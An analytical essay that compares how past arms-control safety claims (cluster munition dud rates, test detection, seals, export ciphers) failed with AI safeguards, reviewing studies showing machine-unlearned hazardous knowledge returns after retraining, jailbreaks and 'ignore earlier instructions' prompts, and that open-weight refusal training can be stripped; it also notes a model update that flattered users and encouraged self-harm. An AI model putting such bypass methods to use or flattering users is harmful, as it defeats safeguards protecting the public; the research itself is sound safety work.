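In July 2023 the United States agreed to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Pentagon said the shells had a failure rate of 2.35 percent or less, according to a news report from the time, *US sending cluster weapons that often fail to detonate*. Østern's *M85 study revisited* says the transfers included large numbers of the M42 and M46, two older bomblets without self-destruct devices. A US Army study in 2000 had put their failure rate at 14 percent. A shell with 72 such bomblets would leave fewer than two duds at the Pentagon's rate and about ten at the Army's rate.

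The Pentagon may have chosen better batches, so the older figure does not refute the newer one. But both figures come from tests, and the M85's record gives good reason to expect a higher failure rate in Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*, Washington also relied on a safeguard that did not depend on reliability, Ukraine's written promise not to fire the shells into urban areas where civilians lived, and US officials said Ukraine had kept to the agreed limits.

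In August 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) disclosed a proposal to send Ukraine more than 10 million additional submunitions from Turkish stocks. The State Department told Congress it was prepared to approve the deal. Most of the submunitions are in artillery shells that the US military retired in 1994. If Ukraine fired them all, even a 1 percent failure rate would leave about 100,000 duds, and a 10 percent rate would leave about a million.

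In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, reviving the argument that better technology makes cluster munitions safer. In its notice of withdrawal, dated September 2024, it said "significant advancements" in the weapons had reduced the risk of duds and civilian casualties. It planned to acquire cluster munitions with improved safety and self-destruct features.

Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in September 2025 in response. It said no munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions, and it rejected the idea that anyone could make a submunition that fails only 1 percent of the time in combat. That rejection goes further than the evidence from Lebanon, which concerned a single type of bomblet made in 1990. But Lithuania named no weapon and gave no failure rate in its notice, as Østern quotes it. Given the M85's record,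 a government that claims its cluster munitions are reliable should have to support the claim with field data.

The most specific recent claim concerns the XM1208, an artillery shell that the US Army is buying from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The Army designed the shell's requirements around a failure rate below 1 percent. In March 2026, Jacobs, Houlahan and three other members of Congress asked the Pentagon what it believed the actual rate was and how it had tested the shell (Jacobs and Houlahan 2026). They said the contract could be worth up to $829.1 million.

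An Army spokesperson told The Intercept that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Pentagon's cluster munition policy. Since 2017, a new weapon has also been able to qualify under that policy through its "advanced features", so the spokesperson's statement does not establish a failure rate below 1 percent.

The XM1208 has the advantage of carrying only nine bomblets. At a 10 percent failure rate it would leave about one dud per shell, fewer than an older 72-bomblet shell would leave at the Pentagon's 2.35 percent. It would meet the convention's limit on the number of bomblets, but they burst in the air and scatter metal fragments, which does not fit the requirement that each one engage a single target.

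The munitions analyst N.R. Jenzen-Jones told The Intercept that there is no public data on how the shell performs in combat. Photographs from Lebanon, published in 2025, show a spent shell of the Israeli model on which the XM1208 is based. If Israel fired enough of these shells there, mine clearers could collect such data by repeating the count they made for the M85.

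## How often the historical claims failed, and in which direction

Governments based rules, or proposed to base them, on 19 separate claims in the six families, including the M85's claimed 1 percent failure rate. Twelve of the 19 failed, two held only in a narrower form, two have held so far, and three are still disputed. Of the 14 that failed or held only in a narrower form, 12 were too optimistic.

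The years in the table run from the claim to the first published evidence that corrected it.

| Claim | Date | Rule that relied on it | Verdict | Error | Years | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured plutonium cannot make effective explosives | 1946 | Proposed licensing of national reactors | Failed | Optimistic | 31 | US government |
| Denatured uranium cannot make effective explosives | 1946 | Same proposal | Narrower form | Optimistic | under 1 | Manhattan Project scientists |
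| Uranium just below 20 percent is safe in any quantity | 1980 | Safeguards and security categories | Disputed | Optimistic if wrong | – | – |
| The Geneva system can identify five-kiloton tests | 1958 | Proposed ban on all tests | Failed | Optimistic | under 1 | US government |
| Distant seismographs can check a 150-kiloton limit | 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Narrower form | Optimistic | about 13 | Seismologists |
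| Seismographs cannot check that limit | 1980s | US refusal to ratify | Failed | Pessimistic | under 10 | Congress's technical advisers |
| A global network can detect one kiloton | 1996 | Comprehensive test ban | Held so far | – | – | – |
| K-12 bacteria with suitable vectors are unlikely to spread recombinant DNA | 1976 | NIH guidelines | Held so far | – | – | – |
| Most experiments need specially disabled bacteria | 1976 | NIH guidelines | Failed | Pessimistic | 3 | NIH |
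| An intact seal shows that nobody touched the material | 1967 | IAEA inspections | Failed | Optimistic | 28 | Los Alamos team |
| Seals, cameras and measurements together deter cheating | current | IAEA inspections | Disputed | Optimistic if wrong | – | – |
| 40-bit keys protect foreign customers | 1992 | US export rules | Failed | Optimistic | 3 | Outside researcher |
| Export controls can contain strong encryption | 1992 | US export rules | Failed | Optimistic | 7 | University researchers |
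| Export controls can delay its everyday use | 1990s | US export rules | Disputed | Optimistic if wrong | – | – |
| Users cannot shut the government out of the Clipper chip | 1993 | US key-access plan | Failed | Optimistic | 1 | Outside researcher |
| TEA1 protects commercial radio users | 1997 | Export approval | Failed | Optimistic | 26 | Security firm |
| GEA-1 is adequate against eavesdropping | 1998 | Export approval | Failed | Optimistic | 23 | Outside researchers |
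| About 1 percent of M85 bomblets fail | 2003 | Proposed treaty exemption | Failed | Optimistic | 4 | Field researchers |
| Unarmed duds are not hazardous | 2007 | German treaty proposal | Failed | Optimistic | under 1 | Norwegian defense researchers |

The total depends on how finely one divides the claims. For example, counting the two secret European ciphers as a single claim would change it. Five of the 12 failures involve encryption, and seven of the 13 claims on other subjects failed. The table also omits several claims that nobody has been able to check properly, such as those about the disabled strain chi-1776 and the IAEA's new seal.

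Some correction dates are also debatable. The uranium claim counts as corrected within a month because Manhattan Project scientists added the condition about hidden enrichment plants in that time, but officials did not start arguing about a safe enrichment level until 1954.

The time to correction varied enormously. Seven of the 14 mistaken claims lasted four years or less, and four lasted more than 20.

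### Why the true failure rate could be much lower

Nobody appears to have compiled a systematic list of technical safety claims from which to draw a fair sample, and the six families probably overrepresent failures.

The public record can greatly overstate the failure rate if failed claims leave more evidence than successful ones. Suppose governments have relied on 200 claims, of which 20 failed and 180 succeeded. If 60 percent of the failures but only 5 percent of the successes left enough public evidence to judge them, a researcher would find 12 failures and nine successes. The failure rate would appear to be 57 percent, when it was actually 10 percent.

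Of the 16 settled claims in the table, 12 failed and four held at least in a narrower form, a failure rate of 75 percent. If failures are *k* times as likely as successes to leave a usable record, the true rate is 3/(3 + *k*), which is 50 percent if *k* is 3, 23 percent if it is 10, and 9 percent if it is 30. There is no good way to estimate *k*, so the table cannot show how often such claims fail in general.

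The split between optimistic and pessimistic errors is also unreliable, because an overly pessimistic claim may persuade governments not to negotiate at all, leaving no regime to study. The two pessimistic errors in the table came to light because NIH had promised to review its rules every year and because Congress had technical advisers who could contradict the administration.

This record includes no secret assessments. Adding them could raise or lower the failure rate, because governments may keep quiet both about flaws they have found and about equipment that passed its tests.

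### How often scientists' error ranges are too narrow

Physics offers a comparison that depends less on famous failures. Scientists usually publish a measurement with a margin of error, typically stated as a standard uncertainty, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. If scientists judge their uncertainties correctly and errors follow a normal distribution, two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than two combined standard uncertainties only 4.6 percent of the time.

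In practice they differ by that much far more often. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later it was found to be off by 0.6 percent, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The study also describes six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, all made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well with one another. More accurate measurements later differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

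Those individual examples could be as unrepresentative as the famous failures of arms control. *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) avoids this problem by comparing 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For seven fundamental physical constants, such as the speed of light, pairs of measurements differed by more than two standard uncertainties 22 percent of the time, almost five times as often as expected. The rate was 16 percent for particle physics and 18 percent for medical research. For the constants, 7.8 percent of pairs differed by more than five standard uncertainties, which should happen less than once in a million comparisons.

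The worst figure, 35 percent, came from exercises in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer. In physics, by contrast, measurements published close together agreed better than those made further apart, which suggests that researchers were influenced by earlier results or shared the same methods. Good practice helps. Large disagreements were much rarer when Bailey looked only at physical standards measured by six leading national laboratories, though the same laboratories did not do nearly as well in chemical analysis.

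Experience alone may not make stated error margins more reliable. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, traced successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The measurements became more accurate over the years, but the stated margins shrank too, so the errors stayed just as large relative to them.

Forecasts were worse. Shlyakhter examined 182 projections that the US government made in 1983 for energy production and use in 1990. Of these, 47 missed by more than 100 times their stated margin. Some of those margins were probably far too narrow to be serious estimates, and Shlyakhter left these cases out of the main analysis. The remaining forecasts still missed by large amounts much too often.

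These percentages are not directly comparable with the 12 failures out of 19, because a safety claim fails only if the error matters for the rule, while a measurement can fall outside its margin and still be accurate enough for practical use. But the studies suggest that selection alone does not explain the optimism in the table, since careful scientists underestimate their errors even when they face no adversary and have no treaty to defend.

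This matters most for claims that give a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the harmful event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The risk from a safety claim being wrong can easily be much larger than the risk stated in the claim. NIH's limit for genes in a certified disabled strain was one survival in 100 million. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance that the certification tests were misleading, and if they were, the gene would survive once in 1,000 times. The expected survival rate would be about one in a million, 100 times the limit.

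The one-in-1,000 figures are only illustrative, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

### What might explain the errors

Five explanations seem plausible: an adversary was looking for weaknesses, secrecy prevented outside review, engineers extrapolated from too few tests, technology overtook a fixed threshold, or a sponsor needed the claim to be true. The table compares them across the six families.

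| Family | Adversary | Open to outside review | Evidence behind the claim | Overtaken by technology | Sponsor with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured fuel | Yes | No | None published | No | Yes |
| Test detection | Yes | Mostly | One test in 1958, later Nevada data | No, detection improved | Yes, for and against |
| Disabled bacteria | No | Yes | Laboratory tests | No | Yes |
| Seals | Yes | Partly | Little hostile testing | No | Yes |
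| Export encryption | Yes | 40-bit keys yes, European ciphers no | Arithmetic on key length | Partly | Yes |
| Cluster munitions | No | Rarely | Tests on hard gravel | No | Yes |

Whether a claim involved an adversary did not determine whether it held. Four of the settled claims concerned only accidents or chance, and three of those were wrong. The claim about the global test-detection network, which was designed to catch cheating governments, has held so far.

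An adversary seems to affect how badly a claim fails. The 1958 experts misjudged how rock transmits seismic waves, and their five-kiloton figure was too low by a factor of four. The M85's claimed failure rate was too low by a factor of about ten. Shlyakhter recommends widening stated margins by a safety factor derived from past errors, and a generous one would have covered both mistakes.

Allowing for the size of past errors would not have helped with seals, because the Los Alamos team defeated every one it tested. It would not have helped buyers of TEA1 either, because the effective key had about 280 trillion times fewer possible values than the stated one. The size of past errors is a poor guide to the size of the next error when someone is looking for the easiest way around a safeguard.

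Secrecy mainly affected how long errors lasted. The claims about plutonium and the secret European ciphers all lasted more than 20 years, while the claim about 40-bit keys, which anyone could check, lasted three.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Matt Blaze found the flaw in the Clipper chip within about a year, although its cipher was secret. Seismologists openly discussed the geology of the Soviet test site for years while the US government kept accusing Moscow of cheating. Seals went 28 years without a broad public assessment, even though many were commercial products that anyone could buy, because few people had the job of attacking them. Secrecy does not make a claim false, either, and the claim for TEA3 has held up so far.

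Most of the errors that did not involve an adversary came from extrapolation. The Geneva experts extrapolated from a single explosion, later analysts from many explosions in the wrong kind of rock, and Norway from thousands of bomblets fired onto hard gravel.

A larger sample does little good if all of it comes from the same unrepresentative source. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that laboratories often estimated their error from repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repetition can reveal random variation, but not a mistake that affects every observation equally.

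K-12 is an exception to this pattern. NIH also had limited laboratory evidence, but its basic claim held, probably because biologists understood the bacterium and did not rely on test results alone. Extrapolation had little to do with the failures of the Clipper chip and TEA1, which resulted from their designs.

Improving technology is the weakest of the five explanations. It fits 40-bit keys best, yet even these were clearly too short three years after the government agreed to quick approval for them. TEA1's effective key was too short from the beginning. In the dispute over reactor fuel, the important change was how much uranium companies wanted to use. With nuclear tests, better technology helped the inspectors.

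A sponsor's stake in the outcome is not evidence that a claim is false, because every family has such a sponsor, including the two whose central claims have held. The biologists wanted to resume their research, and the CTBTO has an interest in a network that works.

Claimants' policy preferences help predict the direction of their errors. The board behind the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report wanted its plan for international control of atomic energy to work, and it was too optimistic about denaturing, a safeguard that made the plan more attractive. The Reagan administration opposed further limits on nuclear testing, and it was too pessimistic about how well seismology could verify them.

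The M85 is the best-documented example of a sponsor's influence. According to Norwegian People's Aid, manufacturers' tests showing failure rates of around 1 percent persuaded Norway and many other countries to buy the bomblet. Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011) accuses the British government of ignoring its field data and repeating the manufacturers' lower figures. Article 36 campaigns for tighter limits on weapons, but Britain did pool its own test results to reach a lower rate, which lends the accusation some support. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action, quoted by King and colleagues, suspected that the 1 percent standard was simply the lowest rate that producers and users thought they could achieve in tests. That is unproven, but what customers wanted also had considerable influence on the 20 percent line for uranium.

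Two cases do not fit this pattern. The biologists who wanted to resume their work accepted requirements that proved stricter than necessary. The American and Soviet experts at Geneva had opposing interests, which should have exposed excessive optimism, but they still agreed on a wrong figure.

Agreement among experts is generally a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated quantities whose true values were known or later became known. The amount of agreement in a panel did not predict how well it performed. Experts whose ranges tended to contain or miss the true value along with everyone else's were usually the better ones in accurate panels and the worse ones in inaccurate panels. Cooke recommends choosing experts by their scores on questions with known answers, but nobody seems to have done this with the people who vouched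 for denaturing or seals.

### Which regimes could absorb a correction

Some regimes changed quickly when a claim proved wrong, and others kept the mistake for decades. NIH adapted most readily because it had written the rules itself and promised to review them, and because laboratories could easily go back to ordinary E. coli K-12.

Timing helped in two other cases. The new seismic data arrived before governments had agreed on a test ban, and the M85 study appeared before the final negotiations on cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says the study informed those talks. By then, Norway and Austria had suspended use of their own M85s, and it would have been harder to ask them to do so after a treaty had approved the weapon.

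The IAEA has acted on only some of the evidence about seals. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes bringing vulnerability assessors into the design process early. The agency obtained an improved adhesive seal this way, though the process took more time and money. But in 2025, thirty years after the first Los Alamos assessment, the agency was still replacing its old metal seals. It could go slowly because it also had cameras and could remeasure the material. It had nothing to correct on plutonium, since it had never relied on denaturing.

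An easy technical fix is not always enough. Correcting estimates of Soviet test yields for geology meant changing only one number in a formula, but officials who opposed further limits on testing had little reason to accept the change.

With encryption, the US government lifted most of its limits long before companies had removed the weakened ciphers from browsers and phones.

The 20 percent line for uranium could be even harder to move. If the review the NNSA planned were to back a limit of 10 to 12 percent, governments would have to amend security rules that many countries share. Companies that have already designed reactors for fuel just below the current line would have to redesign them or accept much stricter security.

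## Unlearning dangerous knowledge in language models

The 1946 plan for denatured reactor fuel depended on taking the danger out of a useful material. Some AI researchers hope to do something similar to language models with a technique called unlearning. They change a trained model's weights so that it can no longer help with, say, biological weapons but can still explain ordinary biology. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether the dangerous knowledge is gone, and most found that much of it remained.

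### Why refusal is not enough

Language models pick up hazardous facts because developers train them on enormous collections of text. The usual safeguard is to train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in place. Users can sometimes reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals.

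Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that removing dangerous knowledge from a model would be safer than training it to refuse, because even a jailbroken model cannot reveal facts it does not contain. Refusal training supports only the claim that misuse is difficult, while successful removal would support the claim that misuse is nearly impossible, at least for users who have no other source for the missing facts.

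Refusal and removal can look the same from outside. If a model answers a hazardous question with gibberish, it may lack the information, or its training may only have blocked the way from the information to the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

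I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who could study every weight in the model would then do no better on the question than by tossing a coin.

### The 2024 benchmark and its method

In March 2024, Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their paper describes 4,157 questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop, although *Exploration Hacking* (2026) puts the released set at 3,668. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the benchmark asked about related knowledge instead and removed anything they considered sensitive. Each question has four options, so a model answering at random should score about 25 percent.

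The team also introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which researchers now usually call RMU. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, known as activations. The method adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = L<sub>forget</sub> + α L<sub>retain</sub>

The forget term shrinks as hazardous text produces activations closer to a chosen target. In the 2024 paper, the target was meant to resemble the activations of a model with a novice's knowledge, while later versions use a random direction. The retain term stays small as long as harmless text (here, from Wikipedia) produces the same activations as before. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Other methods train the model on wrong answers, or run the normal training procedure in reverse on the hazardous text.

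The table shows the results for two open-weight models, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | General knowledge | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | Hazardous biology | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Yi-34B | Hazardous cybersecurity | 45.8 | 29.2 |
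| Yi-34B | General knowledge | 72.9 | 69.0 |

In biology, both models lost nearly 90 percent of their advantage over guessing, while their general knowledge scores fell by only a few points on average. But scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, the general subjects closest to the hazardous ones. The team did not apply unlearning to chemistry, because it was unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to useful knowledge.

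Li and colleagues also checked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, and the team took this as a sign that the method did not "merely mask or hide the information superficially". An automated jailbreak that had worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

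These tests were limited evidence for that conclusion. The jailbreak experiment used only one question from each subject, and a simple classifier can miss information that a more powerful method would find. The paper made a more cautious claim about open-weight models, acknowledging that CUT does not stop people from retraining them on the hazardous material.

### Removed or hidden

If a model regains a fact after retraining on it, a tester cannot tell whether the retraining uncovered old knowledge or taught the fact from scratch. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any improvement on that fifth had to come from information still in the weights.

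The researchers tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The test sets included dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a general exam, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. When the unlearned and original models were retrained in the same way, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy.

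That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 57 percent, which restores roughly 80 percent of the original's advantage over chance. Most of the knowledge had still survived. Deeb and Roger also retrained the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. In the tests on dates, much of the knowledge came back even after RMU strong enough to ruin the model's general performance.

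Unlearning worked much better on one set of facts, randomly generated birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35 percent of the original accuracy, about what a model that had never seen the birthdays could reach. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added to a model late are stored less deeply, and are easier to erase, than those it learned in its main training. If so, tests on recently taught, invented facts make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

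Many researchers nevertheless use such tests. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting information about fictitious authors while keeping other abilities, but its method performed worse when the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material.

Deeb and Roger's test can show that knowledge survived, but it cannot prove that it is gone. An unlearning method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass. The test also needs independent facts, so it does not work for skills such as programming. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds that benchmarks across the field can likewise confirm that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded. Herley made much the same point about computer security in general.

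Even if a model passed every test question, that would not show the dangerous knowledge was gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When the researchers next trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster, which a tester could not have predicted from the models' answers alone.

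Some newer methods are closer to refusal than to erasure, and the papers presenting them acknowledge this. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of hazardous requests to one model by 91.4 percent. But the same model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. The paper concludes that its method mainly steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the facts.

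### What removal cannot guarantee

Even a method that truly removed chosen facts would leave problems for policymakers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, objects to treating a model like a database from which someone can delete an entry. It distinguishes removal, which in its strictest form means training a new model without certain data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Suppression can leave the information in the model, and removing data does not necessarily prevent those outputs.

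Their example of the second problem is an image generator trained without any unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs of the character. Weapons knowledge is even harder to separate out, since much of it follows from ordinary science. Removing everything a model could use to work out a toxic molecule's formula might mean removing high school chemistry.

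Users also bring their own knowledge. Even if a developer has removed a subject from a model, someone can paste a document about it into a prompt and ask the model to explain it. An otherwise harmless answer may give a well-informed attacker the one step they were missing, and no change to the weights can account for what each user already knows.

These arguments are convincing against unlearning as a guarantee but weaker against it as a partial measure, because an attacker would still have to find the missing material elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits and advise policymakers to ask for reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. That standard may suit a copyright dispute, but it is less suitable for an arms control rule, where a single failure could be catastrophic and other governments would want to know how well the safeguard works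 rather than how hard the developer tried.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, list several technical obstacles:

- Researchers lack tests that can show whether a model might rebuild a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps.
- Forgotten knowledge can return after further training, sometimes even on harmless and unrelated data.
- The same knowledge may be dangerous for one user and essential for another, such as a security professional.
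- Each round of unlearning tends to degrade the model a little, and the damage accumulates.
- Unlearning may interfere with other safeguards. A model that has lost its knowledge of software flaws may also fail to spot and avoid them.

Good experimental evidence shows that unlearned knowledge returns after retraining, but the worries about other safeguards are mostly plausible predictions. Barez and colleagues see more promise in using unlearning for privacy, where a developer can at least identify the records to delete. They regard it as one part of a broader system for controlling dangerous abilities.

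Scher and Thiergart include unlearning among the measures countries could adopt under an AI agreement. They judge current techniques insufficient and estimate that unlearning is one to five years from being feasible, though they add that the problem may be intractable for advanced models.

### Attempts at more durable removal

Unlearning can fail even without an attacker. Companies often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail under one common form of compression. The paper proposes a method meant to survive it but does not present it as a complete solution. At the least, a developer who relies on unlearning has to test the exact version customers will use.

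Researchers disagree about why unlearning is so fragile. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes this to damage to patterns that harmful and harmless abilities share. In its experiments, unlearning became vulnerable when general performance fell by as little as 0.1 percent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores, and leave the minor ones almost untouched. The two explanations may be compatible. Each paper reports that a method based on its explanation resists retraining better than earlier methods, but resisting one set of retraining tests does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

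The most promising results come from training a new model. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a second one from random weights to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns only from those outputs, so knowledge that remains in the old model but does not appear in them is mostly not transferred. In some tests, the new model relearned the unwanted ability almost as slowly as a model never trained on the relevant data.

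Distilling into a completely fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

θ<sub>perturbed</sub> = (1 − α) θ<sub>suppressed</sub> + αβN

θ<sub>suppressed</sub> stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, and β sets the strength of the noise. This α is different from the one in the earlier formula and controls how much of the old weights is lost, from none at zero to all at one. A larger α makes the unlearning more durable but requires more training to repair the model.

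At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. The developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, which could be a large saving. But even 60 percent of the cost of training a model is a lot for a leading AI company. The method would be more attractive to companies that already distill large models into cheaper ones, since they could apply unlearning before that step.

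The main evidence comes from models with about 100 million weights that were trained to unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. These are much easier to separate from a model's other abilities than weapons biology is. The paper also reports better resistance to relearning on WMDP, but that only slows the process, and someone with the right data and enough computing power can still teach the model the subject. Distillation also can't repair poor unlearning. In the arithmetic test, RMU had already damaged the abilities it was supposed to keep, and the model distilled after RMU did worse than those based on other methods.

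Other researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge in one place from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine knowledge of a subject to certain weights during training and then erase those weights. In a test with Wikipedia articles, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering the articles did, for the same loss of other knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts knowledge of each sensitive subject in a detachable module, so a company can give only some customers access to virology, for example. Its experiments used models with up to 5 billion weights, and the separation between modules improved in larger models.

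These designs avoid the hardest part of unlearning, finding knowledge that has already spread through a model. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training begins, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that such methods cannot help with an existing model.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) examines what a developer could do if tests revealed a dangerous ability only after training. Proud and Fram wanted a method that removed the ability, withstood retraining and attempts to strip out refusals, and left related skills intact. They used harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge, including geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements.

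The Perl experiments show how hard it is to remove a skill from a language model. When Proud and Fram changed a single layer of the model, they could remove much of its ability to write working Perl programs while keeping damage to other skills within their limits. But after retraining on just eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. Changing many layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 46 to 11 percent in six training steps, and in others the model got worse at another programming language before it reached the Perl target.

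Some of Proud and Fram's other evidence is weaker. Two models refused all 159 questions in a geography test but usually picked the correct answer when it appeared on a list supplied by a smaller model. Across all the questions, however, they did no better than the smaller model, so this is not strong evidence of how much they still knew. Overall, Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

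Their models had at most 8 billion weights, and much of the other research also uses small or old models. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still evaluated a new method on Zephyr-7B, one of the two models in the original WMDP paper. It is uncertain whether the results carry over to the most capable models. Larger models may be better at reconstructing the missing knowledge.

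### Models that users reach only through a company's service

Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for companies that keep the weights to themselves. If such a company lets customers pay for some retraining, it can apply unlearning again before putting the retrained model into service. It can also give approved researchers the full model and everyone else the unlearned one, which would reduce the harm to people doing legitimate work on viruses or computer security.

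In this setting, hidden knowledge matters only if a user can get it out through the service. *DUET* (2026) offers some evidence that unlearning helps. It compared prompt instructions with unlearning through distillation as ways to stop a model from answering questions about Harry Potter. Both at first cut the model's score from about 40 to roughly 5. When users told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the score rose to almost 38 with the prompt-based safeguard but only to 7 with unlearning.

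That was a single simple attack on knowledge of a children's book, and more determined attackers have done better. Deeb and Roger cite a 2024 study in which testers manually jailbroke a model that had undergone RMU unlearning and had resisted many automated attacks. Unlearning therefore does not make jailbreaks harmless, which Li and colleagues had hoped it would do.

For a closed model, unlearning may still be worthwhile as one of several safeguards, because the company can also screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. But it adds little if the same jailbreak can both get past the model's refusals and recover the unlearned knowledge. It also depends on the company keeping the weights secure, since a thief could retrain the model, as anyone can with an open one.

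The claim that RMU did more than hide information was too optimistic, and Deeb and Roger published strong evidence against it about seven months later. The evidence now shows, at most, that unlearning can make some hazardous answers harder to obtain from a model that users reach only through a company's service, often while weakening the model's knowledge of related subjects. That could justify including unlearning among the safeguards for such a service, but not treating a model as safe to release because it has undergone unlearning.

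## Open-weight models built to resist tampering

A company that keeps its model's weights private can back up unlearning with other safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it has to rely on whatever protection is built into them. Since at least 2023, researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive retraining. Outsiders broke two methods from 2024 within months. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked much better, but the longest attack tested in the main study of that approach would cost only about $200 in computing.

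### Why nobody can recall a released model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people used through its service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had proved dangerous, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have removed the copies already on other people's computers.

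Publishing the weights also removes most of the usual safeguards. A company can screen requests and close accounts only if the requests pass through its own computers. It can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can switch the filter off.

The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a little retraining can undo. People sometimes undo it by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose. According to the same survey, people have also retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

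Open weights let outside researchers study the models and let organizations adapt systems they could never afford to train. A safeguard that survived retraining would let developers keep these benefits at less risk. But according to the survey, enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can claim at most that tampering is too expensive, so the safeguard's value depends on how much tampering costs and who can afford it.

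### Rehearsing the attack during training

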